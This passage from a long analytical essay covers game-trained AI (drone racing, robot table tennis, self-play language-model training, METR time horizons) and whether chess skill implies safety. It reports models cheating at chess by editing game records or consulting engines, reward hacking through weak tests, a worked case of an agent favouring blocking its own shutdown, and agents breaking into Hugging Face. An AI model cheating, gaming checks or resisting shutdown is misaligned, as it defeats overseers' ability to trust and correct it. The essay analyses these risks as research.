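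The researchers then measured where the simulator was wrong. They let the policy fly the real drone for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, while an external motion-capture system recorded its exact position. This revealed two kinds of error. Swift's estimates of its own position and speed drifted in ways that varied from run to run, so the researchers used a statistical model that generates random but realistic drift. The errors in predicted acceleration were much more regular. To correct them, the simulator looks up the five most similar moments in the recorded flights and adds their average error. If it predicts an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, and the real drone fell short by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at those five moments, it uses 19 instead. (These numbers are invented.)

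Finally, the policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of real flights and corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so 50 seconds of real flight had been enough.

Another experiment shows how much the corrections mattered. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three alternatives to Swift in simulation: a policy trained only on idealized physics, a policy trained on randomly varied physics, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All three completed the track under ideal conditions, and the conventional controller had the fastest lap. Once the researchers added realistic air forces or realistic errors in the position estimates, none could finish a lap. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had the real-world data. When they gave the alternatives the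 same model of the position errors, all three improved, but still only Swift reliably completed the track.

### Fifteen wins and ten losses

Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest time was half a second ahead of the best human time. Fifteen wins in 25 races puts Swift at the champions' level but doesn't show that it was better, since a racer of equal strength would do at least that well about one time in five.

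Swift's advantages and handicaps were partly physical. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensors measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera delivered only 30 images per second, a quarter of the pilots' rate.

Eight of Swift's ten losses were due to crashes, four into a gate and four into the opponent's drone. The policy's input contains nothing about the opponent. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it had a clear lead and a human would have slowed down to be safe. It had also never trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked. Its vision depended on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

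Swift's trained network itself carried over from a simulated track to the real one, but the researchers had fitted the simulator to that particular track and drone.

### Races and rallies since Swift

Kaufmann and colleagues had organized their own races. A drone racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, with a million dollars in prize money, was a more independent test. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the autonomous system that won there at champion level using a single camera. *SkyDreamer* (2025) calls this the first champion-level victory in a competition organized by outsiders. Some of Swift's difficulties remain. *On Your Own* (2025) lists open problems that include racing among several humans and machines, estimating a drone's position at extreme speed, and improving transfer from simulation.

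Table tennis requires a machine to respond to an opponent on every shot. Ace, a robotic arm from Sony's AI division, plays by the official rules, and Sony kept its speed and reach close to a skilled human's so that it couldn't win by force alone. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won 7 of 13 individual games against the elite players but only 1 of 7 against the professionals.

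Sony says that an improved Ace beat three of four new opponents in December 2025, including one of two professionals, and beat professionals again in March 2026. These later results aren't part of Sony's *Nature* study, but they suggest that Ace closed the gap with professionals within a year.

Ace had a much better view of the game than a human player. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* describes nine cameras that locate the ball and three further devices that measure its spin. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the humanoid robots that played table tennis in Beijing in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and received all their visual information from ten cameras around the table. In both cases, engineers had largely recreated the full view of the game state that a board game provides.

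The humanoids' training also used human data. *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (*Beijing News*, 2026) says that one team recorded more than 100 hours of coaches and professional players. Another team, which had developed its software on a robotic arm that slid along a rail, says it adapted the software to a humanoid in only about ten days. By August two robots had kept up a rally of 77 strokes. In an exhibition, one of them exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. A team leader said that she was helping to prolong the rally, but that her shots landed over a much wider area than the system had trained for, and the robot took large steps to reach them.

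A humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 faster than the human world record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026). The article describes competing with skilled athletes at split-second speed as harder in some ways, which seems right, since a runner can mostly ignore everyone else.

These successes give pessimists good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce expert physical skill as well as skill at games. But racing and table tennis suit the method unusually well. The physics is known, so a simulator can start out nearly accurate. An episode lasts seconds, so errors have little time to build up. The score is clear, and a failed attempt means a lost ball or, at worst, a broken small drone.

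### Simulators that learn from data

When nobody can write down the rules of a process, developers can train a network to predict what happens after each action and then let an agent practise on those predictions. Swift used a limited version of this method. Its corrections were learned from 800 to 1,000 recorded moments, but most of the prediction still came from known physics.

A simulator that has to learn everything is harder to keep accurate, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a significant error, 37% of simulated attempts are still sound after 100 steps. Fewer than one in a million are still sound after 1,500 steps, the length of a full training episode for Swift. Keeping half of them sound for that long would require an error rate below 0.05% per step. A real drone's errors don't accumulate in the same way, because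 it gets a new camera image many times a second and can correct its course.

*SkyDreamer* applies model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system learns a world model, to drone racing from camera images. According to the paper's review of earlier work, by late 2025 no method that turned images directly into flight commands had combined transfer from simulation, computation on board the drone and champion-level speed. The systems that had beaten champions divided the job into separate modules, many of them based on conventional algorithms.

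Agents can also exploit errors in a learned simulator, as the search in Ataraxos could exploit quirks in its simulated Stratego opponents. Suppose a shop's records contain only three prices, and a simple model fits the sales at those prices perfectly.

| Price | Daily sales in the model | Daily income in the model | Real daily sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 100 | €1,000 | 100 |
| €11 | 95 | €1,045 | 95 |
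| €12 | 90 | €1,080 | 90 |
| €15 | 75 | €1,125 | 40 |

An agent that practises on this model learns to charge €15, the price that earns most in the simulation. In reality, many customers go to a competitor once the price passes €13, and the shop's income falls to €600. (The figures are invented.) A real trial would reveal the mistake, as Swift's first flights revealed errors in its simulator. But the shop may permanently lose some customers, whereas the researchers could put the drone back at the start.

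### When people respond

People are hard to simulate, but programs can learn to beat them by playing against copies of themselves. This is possible because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A learner that finds it doesn't need an accurate model of people. Vinyals and colleagues note that a program that plays against a mixture of all its earlier versions will, in theory, converge on such a strategy. Real programs can fall well short of it, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed. AlphaStar used human data partly because strategies learned from self-play alone may not work against people.

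Berner and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They expect their methods to solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams, provided that developers can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once.

Most dealings between people don't meet the first condition, because both sides can gain or lose together. Two copies of a driving program that train only with each other might both learn to keep left. They would never collide in the simulator, but they would be extremely dangerous in France, where traffic keeps right. Self-play would not expose this problem, because every simulated driver follows the same convention.

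Transfer to human partners sometimes works anyway. OpenAI Five trained only in teams of its own copies, but it could play alongside humans without extra training, which surprised OpenAI. Testers said they felt supported by the program. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because everyone on a Dota 2 team shares a goal defined by the rules.

In markets and institutions, people also change their behaviour in response to the agent. A trading agent that practises on recorded prices cannot affect them, but a large purchase in a real market pushes the price up. A competitor may answer a price cut with a deeper one, and a regulator may ban a practice once it becomes common. Records that predate the agent contain none of these responses.

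Real attempts can be easy to run even when they involve people. A large online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of visitors and know by evening which one sold more. Learning from real attempts is much harder when decisions are rare, slow and hard to undo. A company may merge with a rival once in twenty years, and its managers never find out what would have happened if they had refused.

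## Real work turned into game-like training tasks

Developers of language models look for work that can be retried many times from the same starting point, or reshape other work until it can be. Unlike a merger, a change to software can be undone, so an agent can try to repair the same fault a thousand times. Developers package each task as a *training environment*, which consists of a starting state that software can restore, a set of tools and an automatic check of the result. The model makes many attempts and learns from its scores, much as a game-playing program does.

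Turning real work into game-like training tasks carries over the training method from game-playing AI, but not the trained player. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats transferring a method and transferring a trained player as separate achievements. It gives the example of DreamerV3, a learning program that uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks but learns a new model and a new policy for each. Similarly, a coding agent's methods come partly from game research, but its parameters come from a language model rather than a chess network.

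### One coding task from start to reward

Suppose an online shop's software subtracts a discount twice when a customer returns part of an order. The training environment is a small computer that starts with a copy of the faulty code and a short report of the problem. The agent can search the files, edit them and run commands. In game terms, the state is the content of the computer, an action is one use of a tool, and the observation is the text that comes back. Nobody has to write rules for how each action changes the state, because the computer carries out each command.

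The agent searches for the word "refund", opens two files and runs the program to reproduce the fault. It changes four lines, runs the tests that came with the code and submits its work. The environment then adds tests the agent has not seen. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, so no person has to judge the work. The environment deletes the copy and restores the original for the next attempt.

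Training compares several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version of a common method, attempt *i* receives the score

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the group)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. If *A*ᵢ is positive, training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely, including any useless steps along the way. If it is negative, training makes all of it less likely.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Hidden tests | Reward | Score |
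|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | subtracts the discount once | all pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | removes discounts from all returns | one fails | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | subtracts it once, and copies 200 lines of code for no reason | all pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | edits the wrong file | two fail | 0 | −0.5 |

A human reviewer would send the third attempt back, but it gets the same reward as the first. If a poorly written check lets an agent pass without fixing the fault, training rewards that too.

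The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every score is zero. If it solves a task 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time. Larger groups make this rarer but allow fewer updates from the same number of attempts. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a collection of text-based games for training language models, 6,144 attempts at the game Snake allowed 192 updates with groups of 32, but only 12 with groups of 512. Developers therefore need many tasks that the current model sometimes solves. Self-play supplies an evenly matched opponent automatically, but people or other programs have to find coding tasks of the right difficulty.

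### Why programming suits the method

Even some games make poor training environments. *Game2Player* (2026) lists reasons to reject a game, such as needing a live server, lacking a stable reset, or having a goal that takes tens of minutes and cannot be divided into shorter tasks. Some games also lack a clear way to win. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* gives the example of *Red Dead Redemption*, a Western whose missions have definite endings but whose larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

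Programming avoids most of these problems. Togelius and colleagues, the games researchers who doubt that AI can handle unfamiliar video games, argue that programming resembles a game. According to NYU, they point to its clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from debugging and testing, and say that AI has effectively mastered it through extensive training. They therefore don't treat skill at coding as evidence of general ability.

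The comparison also accounts for what Togelius calls a paradox in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an interview with his university's engineering school. A language model can write a playable game from one prompt and then fail to play one. Developers have trained the models heavily on writing code and much less on playing. (GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the claim about playing, at least for short games.)

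Skill at coding can also substitute for skill at playing. In *Game2Player*, coding agents wrote programs that played 43 games. The programs averaged 100% progress in racing games, compared with 18.2% for the best of four models that looked at the screen and chose the moves themselves. An agent can turn unfamiliar work into the kind it has practised when the problem allows it.

But only part of programming resembles a game. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) asked coding agents to build a complete game from each of 140 written briefs. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, scored 41.46%. The agents often produced games that ran but lacked mechanics or content the brief asked for. Unlike a crash, a dull game or a missing feature doesn't trigger an error message.

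Newer models may do better. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version of a browser shooting game in about eight hours, from one prompt and without human feedback. This is one success, reported by an employee of the model's developer, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

### From simple games to mathematics

Training on real work resembles training on games, but a bolder hope is that models can learn skills from games that are useful in other tasks. If a language model could learn to reason through self-play, developers would have unlimited training material without writing any problems.

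Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested this with three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a bargaining game. One language model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward came at the end, for a win, a draw or a loss. Since some seats have an advantage, training compared each result with the average for that seat:

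*A* = *R* − *b*(game, seat)

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3, for example, subtracting that average makes a win from that seat count as +0.7 and a draw as −0.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

The researchers then tested five models on eight sets of questions, six on mathematics and two on science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

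| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The top three are *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that the games mostly brought out abilities the base models already had. Performance in games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is also consistent with this. The base model won 18.7% of games on average, and the model trained on all three games won 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%.

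Other controls make it unlikely that just any training would have produced the gains. The model collapsed when it trained against a random opponent. Training against a fixed opponent, a small Gemini model, helped at first, but progress levelled off once the learner had found weaknesses to exploit. The variety of games mattered less, since Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4%.

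Liu and colleagues also used another language model to look for reasoning habits shared between the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the learner worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Case analysis is a plausible link between poker and mathematics, though these counts can't show that it caused the higher scores.

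An attempt to reproduce SPIRAL's results had mixed success. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The fall amounts to only two problems and could be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain the gap between 45% and 61.6%. On Minerva Math, another mathematics test, the rerun confirmed a large gain, from about 24% to 42%.

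Feng and colleagues think that rewarding only the result lets a model win by rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless outside the game. They changed the score of each game to

*A′* = *A* · *φ* + 0.2 · *ψ*

Here *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, and *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops from turn to turn. A win worth 0.8 counts as 1.0 if the reasoning gets the top score on both. It counts as 0 if the player relied entirely on knowledge specific to the card game and its reasoning neither improved nor got worse. The new version scored 60% on AMC-23 and beat the rerun of SPIRAL on most tests. But GPT-4 read the games and assigned *φ* and *ψ*, so the learner no longer depended on the rules alone. It also had an outside teacher, as DeepMind's chess network did in Stockfish.

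### From arcade games to pictures

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on arcade games could improve how a model reasons about images. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both pictures and text. In their version of Snake, the model saw a position and had to name the best and worst next moves. In a second task, Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned another 0.1. The model trained on 36,000 examples of each task, with no worked mathematics problems.

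| Training | Mathematics with pictures | Scenes of simple 3D objects | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Snake, with random answers marked correct | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Snake, by imitation | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |
| Snake, by reinforcement learning, without hints | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| Snake, by reinforcement learning, with hints | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
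| Snake and Rotation, by reinforcement learning, with hints | 50.6% | 81.7% | 57.1% |

The controls are good evidence that the correct rewards mattered. Training with random rewards had almost no effect, and training the model to imitate the same Snake data made it worse at mathematics and geometry. Game training also preserved the model's general vision ability, with average scores of 72.4% before training and 72.2% after.

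The "hints" in the Snake prompts limit what the result shows about mathematics. GPT-4o wrote these hints, which gave the model mathematical instructions for how to think, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Without them, Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. The large gain on scenes of 3D objects did not depend on the hints, but several models trained on ordinary reasoning problems reached similar scores there, so that gain was not specific to games.

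Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the untrained model scored 45.6%. A score that low looks more like a problem with how MM-Eureka formatted its answers than with its geometry. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other test.

The trained model also did better at some games it had never seen. Its total score over seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251 points. *Ms. Pac-Man* accounted for 700 of the extra points, while the score in *Breakout* fell from 9 to 0.

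### How general is the benefit?

Several newer experiments have also found that training on games or puzzles can improve performance on other tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles alone and gave it 32 attempts at each of a set of very hard mathematics problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 36%, though one success in 32 attempts doesn't show that the model can solve a problem reliably. This design isolates the effect of puzzles better than that of Enigmata, an earlier puzzle study that included mathematics problems in the training.

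*lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that training on a single game carried over to other games and to planning tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues note that these tasks included WebShop, a simulated online shop, which is closer to ordinary work than a mathematics test.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained language models with guidance from a search program. One small model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. The benefit varied between model families.

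In the GlyphBench experiment, Creus Castanyer and colleagues directly compared games with more conventional training material. They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems, then tested each copy on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds.

| Training | Reasoning problems solved |
|---|---|
| none | 56.04% |
| code | 58.98% |
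| mathematics | 62.29% |
| games | 63.48% |

Training on games helped, but it beat training on mathematics by only 1.19 points (uncertainty range 0.38 to 2.02). The test also somewhat favours games because it includes a category of game problems. The changes were inconclusive on competition mathematics and on SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes faults in real software.

Transfer isn't guaranteed even between subjects that people consider close. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that some had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained to imitate solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of such transfer as actively debated.

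The evidence for a real effect is fairly strong in small models, because the better experiments rule out the simplest alternative explanations. But the gains are largest in models with little earlier training, and most of the tests are short questions with definite answers, so better scores give little reason to think that games would teach an agent to run a shop. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) takes a more useful approach by matching 18 kinds of toy game with 400 real-world examples that require the same operations, but its tasks are still questions about pictures.

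### How long a task can agents finish?

Training directly on realistic tasks has produced much larger gains than training on toy games. METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tracks such progress with *time horizons*. It measures how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to an AI agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

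*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *k* = 1, an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is in human time, so it doesn't measure how long the agent works.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two and a half years later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which barely changes the overall findings.

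By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer time horizons, someone has to design tasks that take experts several days, pay people to complete them and find a way to score them.

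METR can run its tasks many times because a program scores most of the results. A time horizon therefore mainly describes work that already resembles a training environment. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where they rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear goals or a situation that changes while the agent works. No task had more than eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Messiness therefore seems to delay progress more than stop it, at least within the range that METR could test.

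### When people judge the result

A METR study from August 2025, *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, compared an automatic score with a human verdict on the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its work passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to merge. The reviewers found missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code, much like the third attempt at the shop's discount fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so the gap between test results and human verdicts may well have narrowed, but the tests alone could not reveal such a gap.

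More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own research staff. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The figure leaves out failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to rescuing a failing task. It still shows that agents often had human help on the long tasks they completed. METR's time horizons measure something different, because no one steps in during METR's tests.

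Research without a known answer can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result, so the weakness probably isn't limited to one developer's model. The paper appears to be the preprint that Buntz contrasted with GPT-6 Astra's game scores.

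Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the division between engineering and research is what one would expect from how developers train these agents. Developers can easily reward an agent for writing a program that runs, but they may not learn whether an experiment was worth running until other researchers have read the paper and tried to build on it.

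### How small errors add up

Mistakes add up over a long task as they do in a learned simulator. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent can't correct any mistake, the chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long, which is one way a small gain in reliability can lead to a large gain in time horizon.

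By the same formula, an agent would be dependable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. If mistakes were equally likely at every moment, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 14 minutes.

Real agents can check their work, so the formula is often too gloomy. Suppose that a fraction *c* of mistakes comes to light immediately, and that the agent then repeats the step until it notices no mistake. If *e* is the chance of a mistake on each try, the chance that one slips through is

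*u* = *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

and the chance of finishing is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, checking makes a large difference.

| Mistakes caught | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 40.5% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

All four agents are equally careless and differ only in how much feedback the task gives them about their mistakes. Programming often belongs near the bottom of the table, because a failed test exposes an error within seconds and the agent can restore the previous version. A misleading email to a supplier may bring no complaint for weeks, and the agent can't unsend it.

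The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't true when an agent misunderstands the task. If it misreads one request in five, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however carefully it carries out the steps. Its own tests won't catch the problem, because it writes them to fit the same misreading. Similarly, an agent that commits to a weak hypothesis can write programs that all run correctly and finish every experiment on time, without any sign that it should have investigated something else.

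## The argument from game play to safety

A common optimist view is that AI excels at closed problems and struggles with the rest of the world. An agent that writes working programs but can't tell that its hypothesis is weak fits this view. Optimists also use chess to support it. Some point out that a chess network pursues nothing outside chess. Others stress that most human work is little like chess, or argue that a system with no world model and no planning can't pursue goals outside a game.

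### A player that cannot object to being switched off

The simplest argument is this:

1. A chess network plays better than almost any human.
2. It has no aims beyond the game. It doesn't try to stay switched on, copy itself or take over its computer.
3. Great skill can therefore come without dangerous aims, and making AI more skilful need not make it dangerous.

Ruoss and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that concerns about the large-scale training of transformers "do not apply to closed domains, such as chess". They add that machines have been better than humans at chess for decades. Both reasons are about the game, so they would apply equally to a network that would do anything to win, as long as it could only play chess.

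A system can resist being switched off only if its input shows that someone might switch it off and one of its possible actions could prevent that. The DeepMind network's input describes a chessboard, and every action it can rate is a chess move. It would behave the same way whether or not training had given it some further aim. In the belief formula for hidden information, the hypothesis that it has such an aim and the hypothesis that it doesn't both give the observed behaviour a probability of 1, so observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probability.

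Staying switched on was not useful in training either, because Stockfish rated every move as if the game would continue. It could be useful in a different set-up. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning if the game goes on, but a 10% chance of being switched off first, which counts as a failure to win. Blocking the switch raises its chance of winning from 81% to 90%. An extra pawn in an even game adds about the same nine percentage points, so training for wins would favour blocking the switch much as it favours winning a pawn.

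The chess experiments with language models help to separate the effect of the player from the effect of the board.

| Player | Software accepts only legal moves | Player has access to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Chess network | plays chess | plays chess, since it can't issue any other command |
| Language model | plays chess | some models changed the game record or asked a chess engine for help |

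The chess network is harmless because it can only output ratings of chess moves, and because the software around it uses those ratings only to play chess. Either restriction would be enough to make it harmless, but an open-world agent has neither.

Optimists can find better evidence in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the board games of CheatBench, although it had the means. An agent that could break the rules and doesn't tells us something about its aims. (Its record in the other categories was not perfect.)

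The argument refutes the strong claim that any sufficiently skilled system will try to preserve itself. But a pessimist can accept that and worry only about systems that act in the world. The result from Ruoss and colleagues is also reassuring partly because they trained a network on a single task with a teacher, whereas developers now train general agents by reinforcement learning on many tasks.

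### Most tasks are not like chess

A more careful argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, because nobody can examine enough positions. In medical research it is knowledge, and in writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. A faster thinker has a huge advantage where computation is the limit, but can't know whether a drug works before someone has tested it.

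*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, quotes the passages in which Narayanan and Kapoor apply this idea to fears about AI. They attribute machines' superiority at chess to speed. They think humans already perform almost as well as possible in many other areas, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI could not outmanoeuvre people as a chess engine does, which supports their view that humans can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs.

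The search-free chess network plays well without calculating through millions of positions, but it was trained on moves that Stockfish had rated by doing that calculation. Its results therefore fit Narayanan's description of chess as a game limited by computation.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim about chance. The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

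*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect forecaster. The second is the forecaster's own error. If *p* is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster.

However, *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of these events really have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 50% chance, but most forecasters can't distinguish the two groups. (The numbers are invented.)

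| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 60% for every event | 0.22 |
| 70% for every event | 0.21 |
| 90% for one group and 50% for the other | 0.17 |

A forecaster who can separate the groups does much better than 0.21, which looks like the limit set by chance to people who can't. The reply argues more generally that we can't tell how random the world is from our present level of understanding. Some events may look random only because we lack knowledge, and some of that knowledge may lie in data that people already have but can't fully analyse.

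### Forecasting, persuasion and proteins

The reply goes further and claims that results are already falsifying both predictions. On forecasting, it cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with human forecasters. The models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. A straight-line extrapolation showed the models catching up with superforecasters by mid-2027.

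These figures don't falsify the prediction, which is about trained humans, especially in teams. Even matching the best forecasters would not be a meaningful lead over them. The figures do show rapid progress, but the disagreement is about whether it will continue past the best human forecasters. If humans are close to the limit, progress should level off around the superforecasters' scores, and extrapolating a straight line from earlier results can't show whether it will.

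On persuasion, the reply cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. GPT-4 was already an old model by then, so the result counts against the view that people are near the limit of persuasiveness. But changing someone's mind in a debate differs from getting them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection to earlier tests. Some of those tests required no sacrifice from subjects, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

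The reply also mentions suicides and an assassination attempt that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious evidence of harm, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained human, because they include no comparison with one.

Predicting protein structures is a better counterexample to the claim about speed. According to the reply, accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed alone doesn't explain such a jump, and people had evidently been far from the highest possible accuracy. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. But both tasks have definite right answers, and a computer can check many proofs automatically, so they resemble chess more than politics does. They suggest that more tasks are like chess than people assume, though perhaps still not most.

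The reply also draws on the history of chess. In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2 and lost the rematch the next year. He then argued for two decades that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, although by about 2013 the human contributed nothing. According to the reply, there is no reason why language models should be different.

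This argument is circular when applied to other tasks, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks aren't like chess. But it is a reason to be cautious about predicted limits, since Levy and Kasparov knew chess better than almost anyone and still misjudged how far machines would get.

### Harm may need only a few chess-like tasks

Even if Narayanan is right that most tasks are not like chess, an agent could be dangerous if it were far better than humans at a few that are. Breaking into computers seems to be one of these, because an attacker who has a copy of the target program can attack it thousands of times, restore it after each attempt, and see immediately whether the attack worked. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without needing to be good at forecasting elections, a task unlike chess.

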